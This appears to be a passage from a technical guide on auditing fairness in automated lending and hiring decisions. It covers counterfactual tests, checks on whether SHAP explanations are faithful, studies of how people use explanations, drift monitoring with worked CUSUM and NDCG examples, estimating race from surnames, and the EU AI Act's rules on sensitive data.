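These measures depend on how the auditor defines distance, including how many dollars of income count as equal to a year in a job. A $10,000 raise may be harder for some people to get than for others. The suggested change may also be impractical. If the refused applicant moves to a new job that pays $5,000 more, her years in the current job fall to zero and her score drops from 1.75 to 1.40. To avoid such advice, some methods treat each suggestion as an action in a causal model and calculate how it would affect the person's other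 details. A related standard calls the route to approval fair if it would have taken the same person the same effort had they belonged to the other group.

### Two audits of hiring software in 2026

Applicant tracking systems are programs that collect job applications and often score or rank them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) presents a tool that checks these systems' decisions one at a time. The tool changes a candidate's protected attributes and known proxies for them to the values of an advantaged group, scores the candidate again, and flags the decision if it changes.

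Barach tested this method on a logistic regression trained on the Adult census data, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as advancing to the next stage. The model's inputs included sex, race and whether a person was over 40. It advanced 12.8% of 14,653 people, with an impact ratio of 0.078 for women. One person scored 28.1 out of 100 but would have scored 66.3, enough to advance, if the inputs for sex, race and age had been set to the advantaged groups' values.

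The tool flagged 8.0% of all decisions, but only 0.9% were rejections that would have become approvals. The other 7.1% were approvals that would have become rejections under the values the tool treats as advantaged, probably because it counts people over 40 as disadvantaged, though older people in the census data tend to earn more. Reversing every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women to 0.449. By Barach's figures, it would also have cut the share of people who advance from 12.8% to about 6.6%, so much of the improvement came from rejecting more people. The ratio stayed below 0.8 because education and working hours also differ between men and women.

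Barach reports that the size of the score change after altering a person's details identifies biased decisions with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for flagging people by group. But Barach defines a biased decision as one that changes in this same test, so the result is not independent evidence that the tool finds discrimination. Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest score changes would find 55% of the wrongly rejected candidates. By the study's definition, an auditor could find all of them by reviewing the 0.9% of decisions that the tool flags as rejections. More usefully, the share of a score attributable to protected attributes was worse than chance at predicting which decisions would change. A large influence often doesn't change the decision for someone whose score is far from the threshold.

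Barach trained the audited models with the protected attributes as inputs, which makes the test much easier. The tool would find nothing in the example lender's model unless someone listed years in the current job as a proxy.

The staffing company ManpowerGroup tested a ranking system in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote CVs for 100 fictional candidates for each of five jobs. Each candidate had a neutral CV and nine variants with the same qualifications but different signals of sex, age, origin, disability, languages or distance from work. Another model converted the CVs and job descriptions into lists of numbers and ranked candidates by how closely their numbers matched the job's.

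The researchers ran 90 checks, of which 86 passed, four gave warnings that needed investigation and none failed. Average scores changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 84% to 92% of the neutral top ten stayed in the top ten. One of the four warnings concerned the neutral CVs, which the system ranked poorly for reasons unrelated to bias.

The results are less reassuring than they look, because the system ranked each variant only against other CVs of the same variant. If it had deducted the same number of points from every CV that mentioned a disability, nobody's rank would have changed. The study's "impact ratio" has the same weakness. It measures how many of the neutral version's top ten candidates stay in the top ten, and every variant has 10 of its 100 candidates shortlisted. Only the comparison of scores could detect a uniform penalty, and in a real vacancy even a small penalty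 could keep someone off the shortlist.

Most variants also changed several details at once. The largest change in rank, 5.3 places on average, was for a variant describing an older woman with a disability, so the study can't show which detail mattered. Yashwant and colleagues ran the experiment only once, and they labelled candidates as qualified or not using a fixed pattern instead of asking recruiters. They present the results as a demonstration of the method, not as evidence about any system in use.

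### Whether anyone can change only a person's sex

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the causal models behind many of these tests. These models assume modularity, meaning each arrow in the diagram is a separate mechanism that can change while the others stay the same. In the Berkeley diagram, sex is a trait that exists on its own and influences which department people choose. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that patterns like this are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, so changing them changes the category itself.

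They compare this to religion. It makes little sense to measure the effect of being Catholic apart from Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection, because these are part of what Catholicism is. An individual Catholic may skip Mass, but if all Catholics went to temple on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing.

In a second example, an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is not a social injustice comparable to sexism. It would become one if society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them as unsuited to it. Rejecting someone for her sex is wrong partly because of such patterns, but a causal model treats them as separate effects that an analyst can remove. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that there is little justification for dividing direct from indirect effects,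 and that researchers should first identify what makes up a social category.

Three years earlier, Kusner and colleagues had defended such models, arguing that an imagined change to a person's race or sex is shorthand for many more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Weinberger (2021) argues in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* that many discrimination experiments change only a signal of race, such as the name on a CV, which researchers can do without changing anyone's race. Weinberger accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race requires social and moral judgement as well as causal reasoning.

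Weinberger's reply seems right for flip tests and for experiments with altered CVs, including name-swap tests on language models. It offers less support for counterfactual fairness, which requires the lender to know how long the refused applicant would have stayed in her job if she had been a man. The lender can avoid that question by asking instead whether it would have approved her without a career break, which it can answer using only her work history and the model. If the answer is yes, the lender still has to decide whether penalising career breaks is unfair to women, and that depends on the social facts that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to examine first.

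## Testing whether the explanations are right

The lender can check a counterfactual by changing the application and rerunning the model, but an attribution is harder to check. Suppose the lender replaces its logistic regression with a boosted-tree model too complex to read directly. In the new model's SHAP report, years in the current job accounts for most of the gap between men's and women's scores. Before changing how the model treats short job histories, the lender needs to know whether the report is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes.

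The SHAP values add up to the gap between a person's score and the average, but this does little to prove that each value is right. If a woman's score is 0.08 below average, contributions of +0.03 and −0.11 add up correctly, but so do −0.04 and −0.04. Auditors have no list of the model's true contributions to compare with the report, so they rely on indirect tests.

### Planting a known bias

An auditor can build a model with a known bias and see whether the tool finds it. The lender might copy its training records, add a made-up branch code that most women share and most men don't, and change some of the women's labels from repaid to defaulted. A model trained on this copy should learn to penalise the code. The auditor confirms this by changing the code on some applications and checking that their scores change too. SHAP should then attribute a large part of the gap to the code.

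The test also needs a control model, trained on the original labels with codes assigned at random. This model should ignore the code, so if SHAP still attributes a large share of the gap to the code, the result is a false alarm. The simulated credit scenarios in SHAP's documentation use the same idea, with errors the programmer introduced.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran tests of this kind on neural image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one, the network had to judge a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so that the network could learn to look for the tag instead of the bones. In other versions they added stripes or blurred the background. They counted a network as relying on one of these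 signals only if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into the class it had been paired with in training.

Four of the methods they tested highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network. The researchers compared each highlighted image with the correct answer, which was the tag alone, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 means moderately similar. The four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag. But they scored 0.46 to 0.61 for a network that ignored it, so an auditor could easily have concluded that this network used the tag too. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. When the auditor had only images without the signal, as someone who didn't know about it might, the explanations didn't clearly reveal the problem.

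*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It proposes a score for comparing types of explanation on this task, and argues that some may detect signals nobody knew about.

Loan applications are easier to explain than X-rays because every input has a name, and Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP. But an auditor can still miss an unknown signal, such as "branch code" near the top of a SHAP report, without knowing which branches serve mostly women. Finding a planted bias shows only that the tool can find biases of that kind. It is worth planting at least one that works through several inputs together, since real proxies often do.

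### Removing the inputs that rank highest

If years in the current job really drives the gap, scrambling that input should shrink it. The auditor shuffles the column so that each applicant gets someone else's job history, scores everyone again and measures the gap. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, give a formula for this:

importance of input j = S − (1/K) Σ Sₖⱼ

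S is the original gap between groups, Sₖⱼ is the gap after the k-th shuffle of input j, and K is the number of shuffles. The paper uses the formula for gaps in precision, but it works for other gaps too. In the lender's refitted logistic regression, men scored 0.14 higher than women, and income contributed 0.20 to that gap. Shuffling income leaves an average gap of −0.06, so its importance is 0.14 − (−0.06) = 0.20, the same as its SHAP value.

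When a model's inputs interact, SHAP and a removal test can give different figures without either being wrong. In the earlier two-input example, SHAP averaged two effects of a short job history, 0.12 and 0.10, to get 0.11. A removal test gives 0.12 because it leaves the applicant's income in place. A difference this small is not a concern. But if SHAP attributes most of the gap to an input and shuffling that input changes nothing, then probably either the report is wrong or the input's effect overlaps heavily with another's.

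Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, do the reverse. They leave a person's five top-ranked inputs alone, add a little random noise to all the others, and record how far the predicted probability moves:

prediction gap = average of |h(x) − h(x̃)|

Here h(x) is the prediction for the real person and h(x̃) is the prediction for a noisy copy, averaged over 1,000 copies. A large average means the explanation left out something important. This test suits neural networks better than the lender's boosted trees, whose scores change only when an input crosses a split. An input could matter a lot and still show no effect if the noise is too small to move it across a split.

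Shuffling can also create impossible applicants, as SHAP's usual calculation does. If the model makes odd predictions for them, both methods may be wrong in the same way, so their agreement wouldn't show that either is right.

### Repeating the run

Many explanation methods, including LIME and some versions of SHAP, use random numbers. Dai and colleagues measure consistency by explaining the model's output for the same person several times with different random seeds, then averaging the distance between the first explanation and each of the others. If income comes out as the main cause of the gap in one run and job history in the next, the auditor needs more samples before naming either.

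SHAP's shortcut for tree models doesn't need a seed, but its results still depend on the reference data, the applicants that SHAP uses to fill in missing values. For example, with the original weight of 0.15 per year, the job history of the woman with three years in her job contributes 0.15 × (3 − 6) = −0.45 if the reference group averages six years. If the lender uses only approved applicants, who might average eight years, it contributes 0.15 × (3 − 8) = −0.75. Both figures are correct, because each is relative to a different group of people.

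To explain a gap between groups, the lender has to use the same reference data for men and women, or their attributions won't be comparable. In a linear model, the choice of reference data then doesn't affect the difference in attributions, because the reference average cancels when the auditor subtracts women's attributions from men's. In a boosted-tree model, the effect of the reference data may not cancel completely, so it helps to repeat the calculation with several reference samples.

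A related check is whether similar people get similar explanations. Dai and colleagues add slight noise to all of a person's inputs and measure how much the explanation changes. A big change might come from the tool or from the model itself. If the trees treat 35 months in a job very differently from 36, a faithful explanation will also change sharply between them.

None of these repetitions can show that an explanation is right, because a method with a built-in error will produce the same wrong explanation every time.

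### Comparing methods that disagree

*Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI* (Datta, Nissani et al., 2022) lists the difficulty of choosing an explanation method among the reasons to doubt that explanations indicate fairness. An auditor can run two methods and count how many inputs both rank among the five most influential. Low overlap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't necessarily mean that one of the methods is wrong.

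Suppose an applicant has one late payment, which is the average number, and the lender's original model lowers the score by 0.9 for each late payment. SHAP gives her late payments a contribution of zero, because her record is no worse than average. LIME gives them a large negative weight, because one more would lower her score by 0.9. SHAP is therefore the right tool for explaining why she scored below average, and LIME for advising her on what to avoid.

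When two methods that should answer the same question disagree, the auditor can change the disputed input on a few hundred applications, rerun the model and compare the scores. A vote among methods won't settle the disagreement. Choosing the explanation that looks more sensible is also a poor substitute for the test, because an accurate explanation of a strange fault should look strange.

### Explanations that are worse for some groups

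An explanation method can do well on average and badly for one group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested this on four datasets by explaining a neural network and a logistic regression with four methods. Their measure, fidelity, is how well the explanation's own predictions match the model's. These are the results for LIME and the neural network, counting the share of people for whom the two agree:

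| Data | Groups compared | Worst group's shortfall from the average | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Men and women | 6.9 points | 20.6 points |
| Law students passing the bar | Five racial groups | 21.4 points | 12.2 points |
| Deaths in intensive care | Men and women | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.9 points | 2.4 points |

When LIME explained the logistic regression, no gap in either column was above 2.4 points, probably because LIME's explanations are also linear. The group with the worse explanations isn't always the minority. In the census data, that group was only 6.9 points below the average, even though the two groups were 20.6 points apart. It must therefore have made up about two-thirds of the people, which suggests that it was men.

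SHAP had no gaps when it used all the inputs, because SHAP values always add up to the model's score. They would reproduce the model's predictions for everyone even if they divided the score among the inputs badly. When Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP to a subset of the inputs, gaps appeared. A lender that shows only the top few inputs in its reports should therefore check how much of the score those inputs account for among men and among women.

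Unequal fidelity across groups can make a model look fairer or less fair than it is. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the approval gap in a readable copy of a model differs from the model's gap by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors. Suppose the lender's model approves 50% of men and 35% of women, and the copy approves 48% and 40%. The copy is 2 points too low for men and 5 points too high for women, so its gap is 8 points instead of 15. The copy could match more than 90% of the model's decisions and still understate the gap by almost half.

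Retraining the explanations helped only partly. A version of LIME that gave extra weight to the cases it first got wrong had smaller gaps between groups on three of the four datasets, but some gaps of 1 to 2 points remained. Fitting a decision-tree explanation to data with equal numbers from each group made little consistent difference.

To estimate the harm, the researchers simulated a law school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. The larger the fidelity gap, the more the officer's accuracy differed between men and women. They estimate that this could mean more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. That number is speculative because they took the officer's behaviour from a study of a different task.

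Dai and colleagues tested more aspects of quality, including stability and consistency, with six methods on three datasets. Explanation quality differed significantly between groups in 30 of 162 tests (18.5%), while chance alone would produce about eight. Eleven of the 30 concerned how many inputs an explanation listed, which may simply reflect how the model treats each group. Another two came from comparing an explanation's top five inputs with the largest weights in a logistic regression. SHAP can fail that comparison while being faithful, because it gives little credit to a heavily weighted input when a person's value is close to average. The evidence for unequal accuracy is therefore weaker than the 18.5% figure suggests, but strong enough that the lender should run every check separately for men and women.

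### When the owner might mislead

The tests so far rely on everyone wanting the right answer, but a model's owner can also produce explanations that hide discrimination. Deck and colleagues quote a warning that laws granting a right to an explanation don't specify what makes one valid, which dishonest companies could exploit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) surveys more than 300 publications and concludes that post hoc explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. A regulator or outside auditor therefore needs evidence independent of the owner's explanations.

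The most useful evidence is outcome data, because the lender's impact ratio does not depend on the SHAP report. The auditor should calculate the ratio from records of actual decisions, including refusals, and check the totals against another source, such as the lender's accounts. A low ratio, such as 0.70, can show that a reassuring explanation is incomplete.

The auditor should also choose the test cases. A random sample of all applications from the past year is better than examples the lender picks, and the auditor can add pairs of applications that differ in one detail. The auditor should choose SHAP's reference data too, since it affects the results.

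Finally, the auditor needs access to the model, not just a report about it, to run the explanation tool independently and repeat the removal tests. The auditor can also check that this is the model the lender uses by rescoring several hundred past applications and comparing the results with the scores on file. Planting a bias also requires the lender's records, because the auditor has to train new models on them. If a vendor refuses all of this, the auditor should give its explanations very little weight, but can still report the outcomes.

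### What people do with explanations

Even a faithful explanation may not help the people who read it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Some of the classifiers relied on a planted signal.

Among people who didn't know about possible signals, the median rating for the faulty classifiers was 4 without explanations and 3 with them. The explanations therefore raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the model. The only group with a median below 3 knew about the possible signals and used TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names. This fits the earlier results, in which explanations worked best for confirming a suspicion.

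People also need to agree that what they see is wrong. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, showed 160 online workers predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. Half the participants saw a model that gave weight to race, and half saw one trained on data processed to reduce this. Each person judged six cases with one of four kinds of explanation:

- the weight of each input
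- the share of people in each category, such as an age group, who had the predicted outcome
- the changes that would reverse the prediction
- the outcomes of similar past cases

In a study by Dodge and colleagues, participants rated the processed model as fairer. They also gave lower ratings to cases where changing the defendant's race would have changed the prediction, and this gap was wider when they saw explanations of the individual case than when they saw descriptions of the whole model. It was widest when they were told that the prediction would have been different for a defendant of another race. But this explanation lowered ratings only among people who already thought that using race was unfair, and a third of participants thought it was fair or had no view. The study measured opinions about the software, so it can't show whether explanations lead to fairer decisions.

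*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) studied the decisions of participants who guessed people's occupations from short biographies with the help of an AI recommendation. According to Gallaga's university article about the study, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted details relevant to the job. These overrides were no more accurate. Schoeffer and colleagues report that when the explanations looked relevant to the job, participants relied on the AI in a way that reinforced errors matching gender stereotypes. Participants seem to have used the explanations to judge whether to trust the system in general, which does little to help them decide whether a particular recommendation is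 wrong.

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to the lender's problem. The researchers asked 350 people to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. Each participant saw two successive sets of ten applications, with a model's prediction for each application. In each set, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. The researchers had added this bias, in some cases through the applicant's gender and in others through the applicant's college, which might be a women's college. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

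Between the two rounds, the researchers told participants that the model was biased. Some of those who saw colleges also learned which ones were linked to women. The table gives the statistically significant effects:

| Comparison | Did people see more unfairness? | Approvals of women relative to men |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations, gender shown | Yes | Fell |
| Adding explanations, college shown | No change | Fell |
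| Disclosing the bias and the college link, without explanations | Yes | No change |
| Disclosing the bias and the college link, with explanations | Yes | Rose |
| Explanations and both disclosures, compared with neither | Yes | No change |

Explanations made decisions less fair even when they helped people notice the bias, and participants' comments suggest why. When shown the bar chart, some justified refusing a women's college graduate by saying that she "didn't go to a good college". Others trusted the model even after learning about the bias. One wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

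Disclosure reversed the loss of fairness caused by the explanations, but decisions made with both were no fairer than decisions made with neither. In every condition, people's decisions were still more equal than the model's. The participants were not loan officers and judged applications one at a time, so professionals who can compare many applicants might do better. Even so, the results are evidence against giving loan officers a SHAP chart and expecting them to correct for bias on their own.

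A 2026 study by Daish and colleagues found more encouraging results. They asked 48 people to decide whether to grant parole, using profiles in which criminal history was unrelated to race or sex. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The average difference in a participant's accuracy between Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 points when participants decided alone to 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with both recommendations and charts.

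Much of this improvement may not be real. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and a gap measured over fewer decisions tends to be larger by chance. Their overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout. Someone who was right 60% of the time about both groups would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points, which are close to the measured results. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of this kind, but the close match is still a reason to doubt the improvement. The researchers also generated the charts from random numbers and balanced the recommendations across groups, so participants had no real AI bias to find.

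### Checking the lender's SHAP report

Someone outside the team that built the model should choose the test cases and set the pass marks in advance. The lender can then work through these steps:

1. Calculate approvals and errors for men and women from the decision records. Score 500 past applications again to confirm that the report covers the model in use, and check that the SHAP values add up to the gap in scores.
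2. Train one copy of the model with a bias planted in a single input, another with a bias spread over several inputs, and a control with neither. SHAP should find the planted biases and attribute almost nothing to them in the control.
3. Shuffle each input 100 times and compare the average change in the gap with SHAP's figure. Investigate any input where the two have opposite signs or differ by more than a quarter.
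4. Repeat the SHAP calculation with ten samples of reference data, and with ten seeds if the method uses random sampling. Report the range for each input. If the top input changes between runs, don't name a main cause.
5. Run a second method that answers the same question. Where it disagrees with SHAP, change the disputed input on real applications and see how the scores respond.
6. Repeat the removal and stability tests for men and women separately. If the report shows only the top inputs, compare how much of the score they cover for each group.
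7. Give the report to several of the people who will use it, along with the measured gap and any known proxies. Include a report on one of the models with a planted bias, and record whether they notice the bias and whether their loan decisions become more equal.

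## Monitoring fairness while the model is in use

A model can pass every check before release and become less fair later, even if nobody changes it. Different people may start applying, a question on the application form may be reworded, or a recession may make applicants with short job histories riskier than before. Drift means change over time in the data a model receives, in its outputs, or in how inputs relate to outcomes. Monitoring means measuring the model's decisions repeatedly to detect when drift affects one group more than another.

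### One application's path through the system

Suppose the example lender is using its first logistic regression. The model scores a woman's application at 1.75, under the threshold of 1.79, and the lender turns her down. The monitoring system saves her application number, the time, the model's version, her three inputs, her score and its SHAP values. It also saves the model's recommendation and the final decision, because a loan officer may have overruled the recommendation. Her sex goes into a separate table that few people can open, and the software looks it up by application number.

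At the end of the week, the software groups the decisions into a window, calculates the selection rates for men and women, and checks whether the difference is within a range the lender has chosen. SageMaker Clarify, a tool from Amazon Web Services (AWS), works this way. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* gives an example with two-day windows and an allowed range of −0.1 to 0.1. Clarify also calculates a confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the window's records and measuring how much the difference varies among them. It sends an alert only if the whole interval is outside the allowed range.

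The alert should go to a named person who can act on it, such as a compliance analyst outside the team that built the model. The analyst first looks for missing records or a changed input format, then checks whether the gap began on the day someone installed a new version of the model. Next, the analyst checks whether the mix of applicants has changed, and whether different inputs now account for the gap. If the cause still isn't clear, the lender can have people review refusals near the threshold while the investigation continues.

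### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The lender can calculate selection rates at once because they require only its decisions. To calculate error rates, it has to wait for outcomes, which takes about a year for a one-year loan. With Clarify, users have to collect and upload the outcomes, and a scheduled job then merges them with the saved predictions, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Clarify Model Bias Monitor*. The merge requires an ID that stays with each prediction from the start.

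Bad outcomes tend to arrive before good ones. A borrower can default in the third month, but the lender can't confirm full repayment until the last instalment. After six months, nearly all the loans with a final result would be defaults, so a repayment rate based only on those loans would be too low. A better method is to compare loans at the same age, for example by measuring the share of men's and women's loans that were 90 days late within six months of being issued. This gives an early signal, though it misses later defaults.

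A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 women apply, the lender approves 350, and 300 of those repay. The lender can calculate precision from these figures, but the true positive rate also depends on how many of the 650 refused women would have repaid. If 100 would have, the rate is 300/400 = 0.75, and if 300 would have, it is 300/600 = 0.50. The lender's records are the same in both cases, so it can't monitor equal opportunity or equalized odds from those records alone.

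One solution is to approve a small random sample of the people the model would refuse. If a bad loan loses six times what a good one earns, as assumed earlier, lending to someone with a 70% chance of repaying loses an expected 1.1 times what a good loan earns. For someone with an 85% chance, just below the threshold, the expected loss is only 0.05 times that amount. Sampling near the threshold is therefore cheap, but it reveals little about people far below it. The lender could also check credit records to see whether refused applicants repaid similar loans elsewhere. These records cover only applicants whom another lender accepted, who are probably better risks than the rest.

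### Too few people in each window

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each week, and one week the lender approves 50 men and 35 women. The difference in approval rates is 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.015 to 0.285. Because this interval overlaps the allowed range, Clarify's rule sends no alert. If the true difference stayed at 0.15, the rule would send an alert in only about one week in nine. The lender would need about 734 people in each group, or more than seven weeks of applications, for the interval around a measured difference of 0.15 to lie entirely above 0.1.

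AWS takes an overlap as a sign that the true difference is likely within the allowed range, but about two-thirds of the interval in this example lies above 0.1. A dashboard that shows "no alert" should therefore also show the interval.

A longer window includes more people but takes longer to show a new fault. If the lender uses the latest eight weeks of data and a fault starts today, only an eighth of the data in the window will reflect it a week from now. It makes sense to run a short window to catch large, sudden faults and a longer one to catch small ones.

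Very small groups can also cause false alarms. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a model whose equalized odds difference fell from 1.000, the worst possible value, to 0.296 when two racial groups with eight people in total were left out. A minimum group size prevents such alarms, but it leaves the smallest groups unmonitored unless the lender pools their decisions over several months.

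### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, carries information over from one week to the next. Each week it adds the amount by which the gap exceeds an allowance, and it fires when the running total passes a limit. If gₜ is the gap in week t and k is the allowance, the total is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + gₜ − k)

The total can't fall below zero, so a run of good weeks doesn't build up credit that would hide a later problem. Narla uses an allowance of 0.11, which is a conventional limit of 0.10 plus 0.01 of slack, and an alarm limit of 0.10. Here is how those settings would work if the lender's gap slowly widened:

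| Week | Gap | Excess over 0.11 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The total equals the limit in week four and passes it in week five, which triggers the alert. With 100 men and 100 women a week, Clarify's rule would not have triggered an alert in any of these weeks.

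The allowance determines how large a steady gap must be to set off the alarm. A steady gap of 0.105 would never set it off, while a steady gap of 0.12 would do so in week 11. The alarm detects gaps in only one direction, so the lender needs a second alarm in case the model starts to disadvantage men.

The main drawback of this version of the alarm is that it ignores chance. A single week with a gap above 0.21 triggers it. If the true gap were 0.10, that would happen by chance in about one week in 17, and runs of smaller excesses would add more false alarms. The lender can simulate several years of decisions with an acceptable gap and raise the limit until false alarms are rare enough to investigate properly. Narla tested the alarm only on a simulated shift, so its performance on real decisions is unknown.

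### When nobody recorded race or sex

All these calculations require knowing each applicant's group, which many organisations don't record. US federal rules have long restricted when lenders outside the mortgage market can ask about race or sex. Where lenders are allowed to ask, the simplest method is self-report, in which applicants answer a voluntary question that the lender keeps separate from the application.

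People who report their race or sex may differ from those who don't, and in the pymetrics hiring data about 60% of applicants did not report their race. The timing of the question matters too. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, then sends everyone a questionnaire asking their sex. All the men and all the approved women reply, but only half of the 650 refused women do. Among those who replied, the approval rate is 350/675, or 0.52, for women and 0.50 for men, so the lender would wrongly conclude that it slightly favours women. Asking before the decision avoids this particular error.

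An organisation can also estimate the attribute. A first name often indicates sex, and a surname and address give some evidence of race. The best-known method for race in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, ignoring other groups. Her neighbourhood is home to 0.01% of the country's white people and 0.05% of its Black people. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for white and 0.4 × 0.0005 = 0.0002 for Black, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 0.0002 / (0.00006 + 0.0002), or 77%. An auditor can count her as 0.77 of a Black applicant and 0.23 of a white one when calculating selection rates. The method assumes that, among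 people of the same race, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

Random errors in these estimates make gaps look smaller. Suppose the lender guesses sex from first names and is right 90% of the time for both men and women, with equal numbers of each. True selection rates of 0.50 and 0.35 would then appear as 0.485 and 0.365, so the gap would shrink from 0.15 to 0.12.

Errors in estimating race are harder to correct when they are related to the decision, because they can make the gap look either larger or smaller than it is. A method that uses addresses is most likely to mistake Black applicants for white when they live in mostly white neighbourhoods. If these applicants also have higher incomes and are approved more often, the approval rate for those still counted as Black will be lower than the true rate for Black applicants, and the gap may look too large. The problem is worse if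 the lending model uses postcodes, because the same address then affects both the decision and the estimate of race. The lender should check its estimates against self-reports from a sample of applicants, looking separately at those it approved and those it refused.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European Union data protection law treats race, ethnic origin, religion, health and some other characteristics as special categories of data, which organisations may not process without a specific legal ground. Sex and age are not among them, so a European lender could monitor its treatment of women under the ordinary rules but would need a specific legal ground to monitor its treatment of an ethnic minority.

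The AI Act of 2024 gave developers of high-risk AI systems a legal ground for processing special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They had to show that other data, such as anonymised or synthetic records, would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data once they had corrected the bias. The ground did not cover many organisations that use a system someone else developed. The European Commission proposed extending it to developers and users of all AI systems and models.

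The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)) and took effect three days later. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* describes an extended legal basis for processing sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and mitigate bias. The new provision, Article 4a, is an exception to the rule that the AI Act leaves EU data protection law unchanged, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amendment also postponed the Act's duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), so the permission applies before many of the obligations it would help organisations meet.

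The "strictly necessary" condition is likely to be the difficult one for monitoring to meet. The National Law Review reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies asked lawmakers to keep that condition, clearly limit the scope and require strong safeguards. If a quarterly check on a sample of applicants would reveal the same problem, a weekly check on every applicant's ethnicity is harder to justify. Permission to process the data also doesn't oblige anyone to provide it, so a lender would still face the problems of self-report and estimation.

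### Changes in which inputs matter

While the lender waits for outcomes, it can check for attribution drift, a change in how much each input contributes to its model's scores. This can happen even if the model's weights stay fixed, because attributions also depend on the applicants. If applicants' job histories start to vary more, job history will account for more of the differences between scores.

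Clarify compares the ranking of inputs in the training data with their ranking in recent data. The example in AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* is a college admissions model:

| Input | Attribution in training data | Attribution in live data |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Grade average | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Class rank | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Clarify measures the change with normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a score that comes from research on search engines:

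NDCG = DCG/iDCG, where DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ)/log₂(i + 1)

Here f′ᵢ is the input ranked i-th in the live data, and a(f′ᵢ) is that input's attribution in the training data. The divisor gives less weight to lower ranks. iDCG is the same sum with the inputs in their training order, so an unchanged ranking has an NDCG of 1. In the example, DCG is 0.05/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.70/2 = 0.715 and iDCG is 0.70/1 + 0.50/1.585 + 0.05/2 = 1.040. NDCG is therefore 0.69, which is below 0.90, so Clarify sends an alert.

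The score is less sensitive than this example suggests. If only the SAT score and grade average had swapped places, NDCG would be 0.93, so an input could become the most influential in the model without triggering an alert. The sizes of the live attributions don't affect the score as long as their order stays the same. Live values of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 would score a perfect 1, although class rank would have gone from almost irrelevant to nearly as important as the top input.

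An alert also doesn't show which input's importance changed. The sample log in AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations* contains one overall score for each predicted label and no field for individual inputs. Since the comparison covers all applicants together, an input could become more important for women and less important for men without changing the ranking. To monitor fairness this way, a lender has to calculate the attributions separately for each group.

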